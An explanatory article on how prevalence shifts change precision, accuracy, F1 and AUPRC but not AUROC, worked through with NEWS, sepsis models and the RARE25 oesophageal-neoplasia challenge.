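# How disease prevalence changes the measured performance of a clinical score

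## What is being measured, and why does prevalence differ between datasets?

A clinical score is a rule that turns findings about a patient, such as pulse, temperature or a blood result, into a number. A higher number means the patient is more likely to have a condition or to develop it soon. Researchers judge a score by running it on patients whose outcomes they already know and counting how often it was right. The prevalence of the condition, also called its base rate, is the share of those patients who have it. Several standard performance figures depend on prevalence, which is a property of the patients rather than the score, so the same score can look precise in one hospital's records and poor in another's. The term also covers future events. If 46 of 1,000 hospital patients go on to need intensive care, the prevalence of that outcome is 4.6%, though papers about future events often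 call this share "incidence".

### A fixed score and a learned model

A fixed score has inputs, weights and a cut-off that stay the same across datasets. A typical example is the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which hospital staff use to spot patients who are getting worse. The Royal College of Physicians (2017) dates its first release to 2012 and describes it as widely implemented across Britain's National Health Service. Anyone can calculate it by hand. In the college's points table for the revised version, NEWS2, *The NEWS scoring system* (2017), a breathing rate of 22 a minute scores 2 points, a pulse of 115 scores 2 and a temperature of 38.4°C scores 1. If everything else is normal, the total is 5. The college's *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017) sets the threshold for an urgent response at 5 and for an urgent or emergency response at 7.

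A learned model is a prediction rule fitted to data by statistical or machine-learning methods. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, built one for the same job as NEWS. Their model takes 97 inputs and adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the trees before it. This gives a probability that the patient will move to intensive care or die on the ward within 24 hours, which they rescale to run from 0 to 100. Developers can freeze a learned model, as with NEWS, but its probabilities still reflect the prevalence in the data used to fit it, whereas NEWS gives points that don't correspond to a stated probability.

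### The two-by-two table

Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, ran NEWS, eCARTv5 and four other scores on 362,926 admissions to seven hospital campuses in the Yale New Haven Health System. A patient counted as deteriorating if he or she went from a ward to intensive care or died on the ward. For each admission they took the highest score before that event or, if nothing happened, before discharge. Scaled down to 1,000 admissions, with a NEWS of 5 or more as the cut-off, their results look like this:

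| | Deteriorated ("ill") | Did not ("well") | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (NEWS 5 or more) | 39 true positives | 279 false positives | 318 |
| Not flagged (NEWS below 5) | 7 false negatives | 675 true negatives | 682 |
| Total | 46 | 954 | 1,000 |

All the basic measures are ratios of these counts. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) illustrates four of them (sensitivity, specificity and the two predictive values) with a test for prostate cancer. For NEWS, they are as follows.

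| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (recall) | share of ill patients whom the score flags | 39 / 46 | 85% |
| Specificity | share of well patients whom it does not flag | 675 / 954 | 71% |
| False positive rate | share of well patients whom it flags | 279 / 954 | 29% |
| Precision (positive predictive value) | share of flagged patients who are ill | 39 / 318 | 12% |
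| Negative predictive value | share of unflagged patients who are well | 675 / 682 | 99% |
| Accuracy | share of all patients whom it sorts correctly | (39 + 675) / 1,000 | 71% |

(Rounding to whole patients lifts the sensitivity slightly; the full data give 84.2%.)

Sensitivity and specificity are calculated within the columns of the two-by-two table, which group patients by their known condition. Precision and negative predictive value are calculated within the rows, which group patients by test result. A doctor at the bedside has only the result. Monaghan and colleagues point out that a patient with a positive test wants to know the chance that he really has the disease, which is not what sensitivity measures.

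Accuracy combines both columns, so when the outcome is rare it depends mostly on the well patients. A rule that flagged nobody would be right about all 954 well patients and reach 95.4% accuracy, far above NEWS, while missing every ill patient.

The positive likelihood ratio is the factor by which a positive result multiplies the odds of disease. It equals sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, here 0.85 / 0.29, or about 2.9. Before anyone looks at the score, the odds that a patient is ill are 46 to 954, or about 1 to 21. Among flagged patients, the odds are 39 to 279, or about 1 to 7, which is about 2.9 times as high.

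### Curves and calibration

At one cut-off, NEWS has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 71%. At a higher cut-off of 7, it flags 142 of the 1,000 patients, 31 of them ill, so sensitivity falls to 67% and the false positive rate to 12%. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate for every possible cut-off. The area under it, the AUROC, measures discrimination, which is the score's ability to separate ill patients from well ones. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient scores higher than a randomly chosen well one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Edelson and colleagues, taking one random observation per admission, found an AUROC of 0.829 for NEWS and 0.895 for eCARTv5.

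The precision-recall curve plots precision against sensitivity. Raising the NEWS cut-off from 5 to 7 increases precision from 12% to 22% but lowers sensitivity from 85% to 67%. The area under this curve is the AUPRC. A useless score flags the same proportion of ill patients as of well patients, so the flagged group contains the same share of ill patients as the whole dataset. The floor of the AUPRC is therefore the prevalence rather than 0.5.

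Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Of 100 patients given a 10% risk, about ten should turn out to have the condition. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) recommends checking this with a plot of observed outcomes against estimated risks. The crudest check, which it calls calibration-in-the-large, compares only the averages. If a model's predictions for the 1,000 patients above averaged 9.2%, they would imply 92 ill patients, twice the actual 46, even if the model ranked every patient perfectly. A score between 0 and 100 is also not necessarily a risk. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) points out that a score of 60 from the widely used model it tested did not mean a 60% risk of sepsis, the organ damage that can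 follow when the body reacts to an infection.

### Training data, evaluation data and the clinic

Each of these figures describes the patients in one dataset, and readers can easily lose track of which one. Developers fit a model to training data, and then they or others measure its performance on evaluation data. A clinic then uses the model on patients who appear in neither dataset. Collins and colleagues say that evaluation data should represent the patients for whom the model is intended. They warn that performance often looks excellent in the development data and much lower elsewhere.

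eCARTv5 has distinct populations for training, evaluation and clinical use. Churpek and colleagues trained it on 901,491 admissions in Illinois. They evaluated it on 1,769,461 past admissions, and then on 205,946 new ones, at 21 hospitals in Florida, Wisconsin, Connecticut and Rhode Island. The clinical population is the patients at whichever hospital adopts it next. Transfers from ward to intensive care were about equally common in the training, past and new admissions (3.6%, 3.3% and 3.0%), but the patients differed in other ways. For example, 27% of the training admissions involved sepsis, compared with 36% of the past admissions used for evaluation. In the data used to fit the model, the prevalence of deterioration was 50%, because the researchers had first removed some of the records without a deterioration.

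A prevalence shift is a difference in prevalence between two datasets, whether or not they also differ in other ways. In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) use the term for a difference in prevalence between the data used to develop or validate a model and the setting where the model is used.

### How prevalences come to differ

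Investigators often choose the prevalence themselves. A disease that affects 3 people in 100 yields only 30 cases in a study of 1,000, so researchers recruit extra cases. *ASD-FEAT* (2026), which presents a dataset of infant videos for predicting autism, uses a cohort enriched in this way. The paper therefore recalculates the precision of a behavioural screener for a general-population prevalence of 3.2%, and reports 12–13% instead of about 26%. In case-control sampling, the investigator sets the size of both groups. Picking 100 patients with the disease and 100 without it, for example, gives a prevalence of 50% regardless of how common the disease is in any clinic.

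Balancing a dataset that already exists also changes its prevalence. *Early Prediction of Sepsis from Clinical Data* (Reyna, Josef and colleagues, 2019) describes a public dataset of intensive care stays, released for a competition, in which 2,932 of 40,336 patients (7.3%) developed sepsis. Later studies used this dataset at higher prevalences. *Applying artificial neural network for early detection of sepsis* matched each septic patient with a randomly chosen patient without sepsis, which raised the prevalence to 50%. *Learning Predictive Checklists with Probabilistic Logic Programming* (2024) drew subsets of 2,200 patients, of whom nearly 37% were septic. Researchers usually balance data because many fitting methods predict "no" for nearly everyone when cases are scarce.

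Balancing the evaluation data, unlike balancing only the training data, means that precision is measured for a hypothetical hospital where half the patients are ill. Churpek and colleagues balanced only their training data. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) uses two datasets, one balanced for controlled comparison and one with the prevalences clinicians see in practice.

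Referral changes prevalence, even when nobody intends it to. Suppose a general practitioner sees 1,000 patients with a certain symptom, of whom 20 have a serious disease, and refers 100 of them to hospital, including 15 of the 20. The prevalence is 2% in the practice and 15% in the hospital clinic. Emergency departments select patients for admission in a similar way. In the data of Dutta and colleagues, 0.3% of the emergency visits that ended without admission involved sepsis, compared with 10.0% of those that led to admission. Prevalence can rise again when hospitals refer patients to specialist hospitals. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports sepsis in 2.2% to 7.1% of encounters across four US health systems, with the higher rates at the centres that take referrals from other hospitals.

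Prevalence also varies with season and region, which Godau and colleagues list among the common causes of such differences. Influenza accounts for a larger share of the coughs seen at a clinic in winter than in summer. In the public sepsis dataset, prevalence was 8.8% in the Boston hospital system and 5.7% in the Atlanta one under the same labelling rule, though geography is surely not the only difference between them.

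Measured prevalence can change with the definition of the outcome, even when the patients are the same. Dutta and colleagues applied three definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 hospital encounters. Prevalence was 2.9% under Sepsis-3, the consensus definition common in research, 2.0% under a definition designed for public health surveillance, and 1.2% under one based on a US government measure of hospital quality. Exclusion rules can also change prevalence. Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour without a blood count on record, because the model's scores were unreliable that early. At the University of Michigan, this exclusion alone lowered the prevalence from 5.9% to 4.1%.

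### Counting patients or counting hours

The largest differences in prevalence can come from the unit of counting. Many hospital models produce a new prediction every hour or every few minutes, and an evaluation may treat each prediction as a separate case. Suppose a ward has 1,000 admissions of 35 hours each, and 70 of them involve sepsis. Prevalence by admission is 7%. Hourly predictions produce 35,000 records, and a record counts as positive only if it falls close to the onset of sepsis or after it. If each septic patient has ten positive hours and 25 negative ones, 700 records are positive, and prevalence by hour is 2%.

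These round numbers are close to the real ones. In the public sepsis dataset, Reyna and colleagues labelled hours as positive starting six hours before onset, and their patients had about 35 hourly rows each. *Improving Clinical Decision Support through Interpretable Machine Learning and Error Handling* (2023) divided the same stays into 463,693 time windows, of which 9,646 (2%) were positive.

Prevalence falls further when each prediction counts as a separate case and covers only a short period. At the hospital Wong and colleagues studied, 7.1% of encounters involved sepsis, and the model made a prediction every 15 minutes. One alert in 60 was followed by the onset of sepsis within four hours, which is odds of 1 to 59. Sensitivity was 42% and the false positive rate was 7%, giving a positive likelihood ratio of 6. Dividing the odds by 6 gives about 1 to 354, so only about 0.3% of the predictions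 can have been positive cases. Counting scan slices instead of patients has a similar effect, because a patient with one tumour may contribute two slices that show it and fifty that do not.

Changing the unit of analysis from admissions to single observations also changes sensitivity and specificity. In Edelson and colleagues' data, prevalence was 4.6% per admission but only about 1.1% per observation (calculated from their published rates). At the same NEWS cut-off of 5, sensitivity was 84% per admission and 52% per observation, while specificity was 71% and 94.5%. A patient's highest score over a whole stay is more likely to reach the cut-off than a single score because it is taken from many readings.

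Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated one sepsis model per hospitalization and per prediction. Precision was 14.5% per hospitalization and about 4% per prediction, and the AUROC was 0.86 and 0.62 respectively. They argue that the per-hospitalization method tends to inflate the AUROC because it treats patients with and without sepsis differently. It takes a septic patient's highest score from the eight hours before onset, but any other patient's from the entire stay, and the stays of patients without sepsis are usually shorter. They also see a limitation in per-prediction evaluation, since its results depend on the time window chosen.

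### Pure prevalence shift

In a pure prevalence shift, only the proportion of ill patients changes between the two datasets. The distribution of scores among ill patients is the same in both, and so is the distribution among well patients. Machine learning researchers call this label shift. In symbols, P(ill) changes while P(score | ill) and P(score | well) stay the same.

Removing well patients at random changes only the prevalence. Suppose we keep all 46 ill patients from the 1,000 above and a random third of the 954 well ones. About 318 well patients remain, and NEWS flags about 93 of them, still 29%. The ill patients and their scores are the same as before, but prevalence has risen from 4.6% to 46 / 364, or 12.6%. Godau and colleagues also assume that only prevalence changes in their work on medical images. They justify this assumption for cases where the disease causes the appearance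 of the image, and they exclude changes in how the disease shows itself or how the scanner records it.

Other shifts also change the case-mix: patients' ages, severity, other illnesses, and how hard the cases are to tell apart. In Edelson and colleagues' study, 1.3% of admissions at one campus went from the ward to intensive care, compared with 5.5% at another. The second campus also had older patients (median age 73 against 65) and about twice the rate of heart failure (31% against 14%). A patient with heart failure may breathe fast and score points on NEWS without being about to deteriorate, so there is little reason to expect patients who don't deteriorate to have the same distribution of scores at both campuses.

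Most of the causes above change the mix of patients within the ill and well groups as well as the prevalence. Referral selects patients by how ill they look. A stricter definition of sepsis moves borderline patients from the ill group to the well group, which changes both. Case-control sampling changes only the prevalence if the controls are a random draw from the same clinic's well patients, but not if they are healthy volunteers. A seasonal surge may come close to changing only the prevalence, provided that the extra cases resemble the usual ones and the other patients stay the same. A prevalence of 12.6% could come from a thinned-out dataset or from a ward full of older, sicker people, and telling them apart requires comparing scores between datasets separately for ill and well patients.

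## Why does precision change when the score has not?

A pure prevalence shift changes the ratio of ill to well patients but not the score's sensitivity or false positive rate. Precision depends on all three, so it changes too. Among the 1,000 Yale admissions above, NEWS flagged 318 patients, of whom 39 were ill, so its precision was 39 / 318, or 12%. After two thirds of the well patients are removed at random, NEWS flags the same 39 ill patients but only about 93 well ones, so its precision is 39 / 132, or 30%.

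### Precision from Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule converts sensitivity into precision, and it follows from counting the same patients in two ways. The share of all patients who are both ill and flagged equals prevalence times sensitivity. It also equals the share of patients whom the score flags, times precision. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives:

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / share flagged

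The flagged group consists of true positives and false positives, so:

share flagged = sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

*On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (Brabec, Komárek and colleagues, 2020) uses this formula to treat precision as a function of prevalence, with sensitivity and the false positive rate held fixed.

In *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care*, a guide for makers of diagnostic tests, Graziadio, Winter and colleagues (2020) apply a test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity to two groups of 1,000 people, one with 50% prevalence and one with 5%. The table adds a third group with 1% prevalence.

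| Prevalence | Ill | True positives | Well | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 450 | 500 | 100 | 450 / 550 = 82% |
| 5% | 50 | 45 | 950 | 190 | 45 / 235 = 19% |
| 1% | 10 | 9 | 990 | 198 | 9 / 207 = 4% |

The formula gives the same answers without the counts. At 5% prevalence, precision is (0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95), which is 0.045 / 0.235, or 19%.

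Between the top row and the bottom one, false positives only about double, from 100 to 198, while true positives fall from 450 to 9. Precision is low for a rare disease mainly because so few patients are ill.

### The same rule in odds

Bayes' rule is easier to use with odds, which are the probability of being ill divided by the probability of being well. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 1 to 4. We can write the rule once for flagged patients who are ill and once for flagged patients who are well, then divide the first by the second. The share flagged cancels, which leaves:

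odds of disease after a positive result = positive likelihood ratio × odds before it

The test above has a positive likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.2, or 4.5. At 5% prevalence, the odds of disease before the test are 5 to 95, or 0.053. A positive result multiplies those odds by 4.5, giving 0.237. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them to a probability, which here is 0.237 / 1.237, or 19%. At 1% prevalence, a positive result raises the odds from 0.010 (1 to 99) to 0.045, which is a probability of 4.3%.

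The likelihood ratio stays at 4.5, and only the starting odds change. When a condition is rare, odds and probability are almost equal, so precision is roughly the likelihood ratio times the prevalence. At 1% prevalence, this approximation gives 4.5%, and the exact value is 4.3%. Halving such a low prevalence nearly halves the precision. At higher prevalences, precision rises more slowly because it cannot exceed 100%.

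Even a very specific score loses precision if the condition is rare enough. Brabec and colleagues plot precision against prevalence for a hypothetical detector with a sensitivity of 60% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, which give a likelihood ratio of 600. By the formula, its precision is 86% when 1 case in 100 is positive, 38% when 1 in 1,000 is, and 6% when 1 in 10,000 is.

The odds form also handles a second test. In *Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem*, a set of lecture slides, Vrieze (2016) applies a test with a likelihood ratio of 8.75 in two clinics. A positive result means an 8% chance of disease in the clinic where prevalence is 1%, and a 74% chance in the one where it is 25%. He then adds a second test with a likelihood ratio of 14. Two positive results raise the chance to 98% in the clinic with 25% prevalence, and would raise it to 55% in the other. The first test acts much as referral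 does, by selecting a group with a higher prevalence for the second. Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the two tests make their mistakes independently, and Vrieze warns that such tests are rare.

### Negative predictive value, accuracy and F1

The other summary figures also differ greatly across the same three groups of 1,000 people. F1, which machine learning papers often report, is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity. It equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives, and does not include true negatives.

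| Measure | 50% prevalence | 5% prevalence | 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 82% | 19% | 4% |
| Negative predictive value | 400 / 450 = 89% | 760 / 765 = 99.3% | 792 / 793 = 99.9% |
| Accuracy | 850 / 1,000 = 85% | 805 / 1,000 = 80.5% | 801 / 1,000 = 80.1% |
| Accuracy if nobody is flagged | 50% | 95% | 99% |
| F1 | 900 / 1,050 = 0.86 | 90 / 285 = 0.32 | 18 / 217 = 0.08 |

As prevalence falls, negative predictive value rises while precision falls. At 1% prevalence the negative predictive value is 99.9%, but 99% of people are well before anyone tests them. A negative result lowers the chance of disease from 1 in 100 to 1 in 793. It multiplies the odds of disease by the share of ill patients whom the test misses, divided by the test's specificity, which here is 0.1 / 0.8, or one eighth. This factor is the same at all three prevalences.

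Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the numbers of ill and well patients. For this test it lies between 80% and 90%, and it moves towards the specificity of 80% as the disease becomes rarer. The rule that flags nobody had an accuracy of 95.4% on the Yale admissions. At 1% prevalence its accuracy rises to 99%, because 990 of 1,000 people are well. That is 19 percentage points higher than the test's accuracy, even though the rule misses all ten ill people.

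F1 falls with precision, and Brabec and colleagues show that a change in prevalence can also change which of two tests has the higher F1. Suppose a stricter test has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 98%. At 50% prevalence its F1 is 0.74, below the original test's 0.86. At 5% prevalence the order reverses, with 0.61 for the stricter test and 0.32 for the original. The tests themselves have not changed, but the stricter test misses many ill people, which lowers its F1 more when the disease is common, while the original test's false positives have more effect when it is rare.

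When only prevalence changes, the test with the higher likelihood ratio at its fixed cut-off has the higher precision at every prevalence, though the size of its lead varies a great deal. Bentley, Catanzaro and Ganiats (2012), in *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes*, compared two tests for latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet made the person ill. They assumed a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 99% for QuantiFERON, and 88% and 86% for T-SPOT. They applied both tests to five countries, on the simplifying assumption that only prevalence differed. At the 4.7% prevalence they used for the United States, these figures imply a precision of 80% for QuantiFERON and 24% for T-SPOT. At the 54.6% they used for the Ivory Coast, the figures imply 99% and 88%.

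However, T-SPOT finds more of the infected people, so a health service might still prefer it. Bentley and colleagues calculated that, for each extra true positive, it would produce about 38 extra false positives in the United States and 1.5 in the Ivory Coast. They conclude that local prevalence should be considered when choosing a test and setting the cut-off for a positive result.

### Meehl and Rosen's argument

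The comparison with a rule that ignores the test goes back at least to Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*. Clinical psychologists used "cutting scores", or cut-offs on test scales, to help decide on a patient's diagnosis and treatment. Meehl and Rosen pointed out that a clinician can often be right most of the time just by knowing how common each outcome is. They called a test efficient only if it led to more correct decisions than prevalence alone would. They thought it difficult or impossible to judge most published tests by this standard, partly because authors almost never reported the prevalence.

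One standard for a test is that it should be more accurate than the best guess made without it. When fewer than half of the patients are ill, that guess is to flag nobody. The test and the guess differ only on the patients the test flags, where the test is right about the true positives and wrong about the false positives. The test is therefore more accurate only if true positives outnumber false positives, which means its precision is above 50%. Equivalently, the likelihood ratio times the odds of illness before the test must exceed 1. For the test with a likelihood ratio of 4.5, this requires a prevalence above 1 / 5.5, or about 18%.

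Vrieze illustrates the argument with figures from a 1998 study of the F scale of the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Psychologists use this scale to spot people who exaggerate their symptoms.

| Prevalence | Cut-off | Precision | Accuracy with the scale | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 90 | 72% | 82% | 55% |
| 45% | 100 | 80% | 88% | 55% |
| 16% | 90 | 38% | 74% | 84% |
| 16% | 100 | 50% | 84% | 84% |

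At 45% prevalence, the scale is far more accurate than flagging nobody. At 16%, the lower cut-off makes more mistakes than flagging nobody, and the higher cut-off, with a precision of exactly 50%, makes the same number.

This standard exposes inflated claims about accuracy, but it is a poor guide to whether a test is worth using because it counts a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad. Vrieze gives the example of patients with a 1% risk of suicide. If a missed case is 1,000 times as harmful as an unnecessary admission, admitting all of them does less expected harm than admitting none, even though 99% of the admissions are unnecessary. NEWS, with a precision of 12%, also fails the 1955 standard, but a hospital may gladly accept seven false alarms for each patient caught in time.

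*Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* reports that Meehl and Rosen also saw their colleagues treat the sensitivity of a sign as its precision. Doctors make the same mistake. *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* presents a problem adapted from a study by Eddy, who found that physicians often could not combine the figures correctly. In the problem, breast cancer affects 1% of the women in a screening programme, and a mammogram is positive in 80% of those with cancer and 9.6% of those without it. The likelihood ratio is 8.3 and the starting odds are 1 to 99, so a woman with a positive mammogram has a 7.8% chance of cancer. Someone who answers "about 80%" has mistaken the sensitivity for the precision.

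### The RARE25 challenge

*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of RARE25, a competition between image-recognition models that measured the effect of prevalence on real medical data. The models had to detect neoplasia, which covers early cancer and the abnormal growth that can precede it, in patients with Barrett's oesophagus. In this condition, long-term acid reflux changes the lining of the lower oesophagus and raises the risk of cancer. Doctors inspect the lining regularly with a camera, but well under 1% of patients a year develop cancer, so nearly all the images are free of it.

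Eleven teams from seven countries submitted final models. The organisers gave them 3,095 labelled images for training, 158 of which (5.1%) showed neoplasia. They kept back a test set of 3,232 images with neoplasia and 23,176 without, a prevalence of 12.2%. The main measure was precision at the cut-off where a model detects 90% of the neoplasia images.

Jaspers and colleagues calculated this measure on the full test set and again with one neoplasia image for every 100 without, a ratio they consider realistic for routine check-ups. They kept all 23,176 images without neoplasia and drew about 232 neoplasia images at random, allowing repeats. They did this 1,000 times and reported the median. Because they drew the neoplasia images at random from the same set, only the prevalence changed by design.

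| | Full test set (12.2%) | Resampled to 1:100 (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest precision at 90% sensitivity | 0.320 (team IMSY) | 0.035 (team IMSY) |
| Highest AUPRC | 0.822 (team IMSY) | 0.532 (team UT) |

Team IMSY, from the German Cancer Research Center, had the best precision in both cases, but its precision fell to about a ninth of its earlier value. No team reached 4% precision at a ratio of 1 to 100.

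The odds formula predicts nearly all of this fall. On the full set, the odds of neoplasia before a result are 3,232 / 23,176, or 0.139. A precision of 0.320 means the odds after a positive result are 0.320 / 0.680, or 0.471. Dividing 0.471 by 0.139 gives a likelihood ratio of about 3.4. At odds of 1 to 100, the same ratio should give odds of 0.034 after a positive result and a precision of 0.033, compared with the published median of 0.035. The small gap probably comes from the resampling, since each round sets the cut-off for 90% sensitivity from only about 232 neoplasia images.

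On the full set, the model must have flagged about 2,909 images with neoplasia and 6,180 without. In the resampled data, it flags about 209 with neoplasia but still about 6,180 without, because the organisers removed none of the images without neoplasia. A doctor would see about 30 false alarms for each correct one, up from about two.

IMSY kept its lead in precision after the resampling because, at a fixed sensitivity, the model with the fewest false positives has the highest precision whatever the prevalence. AUPRC combines precision over all sensitivities, so the ranking on AUPRC can change with prevalence. IMSY led on the full set, but at a ratio of 1 to 100 the highest median belonged to UT, a team from the University of Tokyo. This change is probably not due to chance in the resampling, because IMSY came first on AUPRC in almost none of the 1,000 rounds. UT came first in 58.0% of them,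 and two other teams in 40.2% and 1.4%.

Team sk, from Japan, reported an AUROC of 0.832 in the development phase and 0.820 on the full dataset, so its model separated the images about equally well in both. Its precision at 90% sensitivity, however, rose from 0.015 in the development phase to 0.163 on the full dataset. Another team reported that the prevalence in the development phase was 1%.

Team SAINTS, from the University of York, set aside a fifth of the training images for checking and reported 97.25% accuracy on them. Flagging no images would have given an accuracy of about 95%. The team's published rates correspond to finding 21 of 32 neoplasia images, with 6 false positives among 587 other images, so precision was 78%. With the same sensitivity and false positive rate, precision would be 39% if there were one neoplasia image for every 100 others.

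That 39% is uncertain because it rests on only six false positives. With three it would be 56%, and with twelve, 24%. Brabec and colleagues prove that if the true sensitivity and false positive rate are each within 10% of their measured values, the calculated precision is off by at most 10 percentage points at any prevalence. They therefore advise building a test set that measures both rates well and then calculating precision for the prevalence of interest, instead of resampling the data to match that prevalence. In RARE25 the formula uses all 3,232 neoplasia images, whereas each resampled set contains about 232. Resampling does show how much the results would vary in a dataset with so few cases, which was one of the organisers' aims.

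### Reading a published precision

A precision figure cannot be interpreted without the prevalence at which it was measured. Brabec and colleagues ask authors to state the ratio of positive to negative cases whenever they report a precision-recall curve, and Graziadio and colleagues consider it invalid to compare tests on their predictive values unless the prevalence was the same. For example, IMSY's precision of 0.320 corresponds to a modest likelihood ratio of 3.4 at a prevalence of 12.2%. At 1%, the same precision would require an excellent ratio of 47. At 32%, it would mean a ratio of 1, which is no better than flagging patients at random.

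## Which summary curves depend on prevalence?

Precision describes a score at one cut-off, while the ROC and precision-recall curves cover every cut-off. Many papers report only the area under one or both curves. In a pure prevalence shift, the ROC curve and its area (the AUROC) stay the same, but the precision-recall curve and its area (the AUPRC) change because precision does.

### Why AUROC stays the same

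A pure prevalence shift leaves sensitivity and the false positive rate unchanged at every cut-off, because sensitivity is calculated only from patients with the disease and the false positive rate only from patients without it. The ROC curve and the area under it therefore stay the same.

Counting pairs of patients also shows that the AUROC does not depend on prevalence. Suppose two ill patients score 4 and 8, and four well patients score 1, 2, 3 and 5. The ill patient scores higher in seven of the eight pairs of one ill and one well patient, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. Now suppose there are ten times as many well patients with the same mix of scores. The ill patient scores higher in 70 of 80 pairs, so the AUROC is still 0.875, although prevalence has fallen from 33% to 5%. Precision at a cut-off of 4 has fallen from 2/3 to 2/12.

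Sameni (2025), in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves*, gives the general formula:

AUROC = ∫ f(x) F(x) dx

Here f(x) is the distribution of scores among ill patients, and F(x) is the share of well patients who score below x. The formula averages the share of well patients whom each ill patient outscores, without using prevalence.

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, simulated datasets of 10,000 cases with scores drawn from fixed distributions. They used one positive case for every 99, 9 or 1 negative cases and ran 1,000 simulations at each ratio. The median AUROC was the same at all three ratios, but the AUPRC changed drastically.

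A change in prevalence leaves the AUROC unchanged if the extra well patients' scores are distributed like those of the original well patients, but not necessarily otherwise. If the 36 extra patients in the small example all scored 0, the ill patient would score higher in 79 of 80 pairs, and the AUROC would rise to 0.99. The precision-recall curve would not change, because only a cut-off below every ill patient's score would flag the extra patients. Richardson and colleagues found the same pattern in real data on which parts of an antibody bind to their target. Adding negative cases at random changed the AUPRC but not the AUROC, whereas adding only the lowest-scoring ones changed the AUROC but not the AUPRC.

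### Sampling error when few patients are ill

Prevalence does not change the true AUROC, but it affects how precisely a study can measure it. Beam (2023), in *Resolving power*, simulated datasets of 10,000 cases, of which 100 (1%) were positive. For a score with a true AUROC of 0.65, 95% of the measured values fell between 0.596 and 0.702. If half the cases were positive, Beam's approximate formula for the standard error would give a range of about 0.64 to 0.66.

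The 1% dataset contains 990,000 pairs but only 100 positive cases, so one ill patient with an unusually low score affects 9,900 pairs. When the outcome is rare, the AUROC of the same score can therefore differ quite a lot between two studies by chance, even if their patients come from the same population.

### How the precision-recall curve moves

Williams (2021), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, writes precision in terms of r, the number of ill patients divided by the number of well ones:

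precision = sensitivity / (sensitivity + false positive rate / r)

This formula is Bayes' rule again, and prevalence affects it only through r. Suppose one cut-off of score A has a sensitivity of 50% and a false positive rate of 5%. At 10% prevalence, r is 1/9, so precision is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05 × 9), or 0.53. The table applies the formula to four of score A's cut-offs.

| Sensitivity | False positive rate | Precision at 50% prevalence | At 10% | At 1% |
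|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5% | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 5% | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| 95% | 50% | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.02 |

The first two columns define the ROC curve, which is the same for all three prevalences. The precision-recall curve plots the first column against one of the last three, so it falls as the disease becomes rarer. It falls further at loose cut-offs than at strict ones. When prevalence drops from 50% to 1%, precision at the strictest cut-off falls to about a third of its original value, and precision at the loosest falls to about a thirty-fifth.

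Williams tested the formula on a simple simulated problem. He measured a precision-recall curve on 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative cases, then used the formula to predict the curve for one positive per ten negatives. The prediction agreed well with a curve measured on 500 positive and 5,000 negative cases.

The prevalence in the formula comes from the evaluation data. In principle, the prevalence in the training data should not affect either curve. Williams points out that fitting a model at a different prevalence adds the same constant to every patient's log odds of disease. This changes the probabilities but not the order of the patients, and both curves use the probabilities only to rank patients.

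### The floor and the area

Williams's formula confirms that the AUPRC of a useless score equals the prevalence. If the score flags a share p of both diseased and healthy people, its precision is p / (p + p/r), where r is the ratio of diseased to healthy people. This simplifies to r / (1 + r), which is the prevalence whatever the value of p, so the precision-recall curve is a flat line at that height. Sameni notes that the curve for any score ends at this height, because the lowest cut-off flags everybody.

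*Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of a rare heart-rhythm condition, points out that a perfect ranking has an AUPRC of 1 at any prevalence. The AUPRC expected by chance, however, equals the prevalence, so a score of 0.4 is worse than chance if 50% of patients are ill and far above chance if 1% are.

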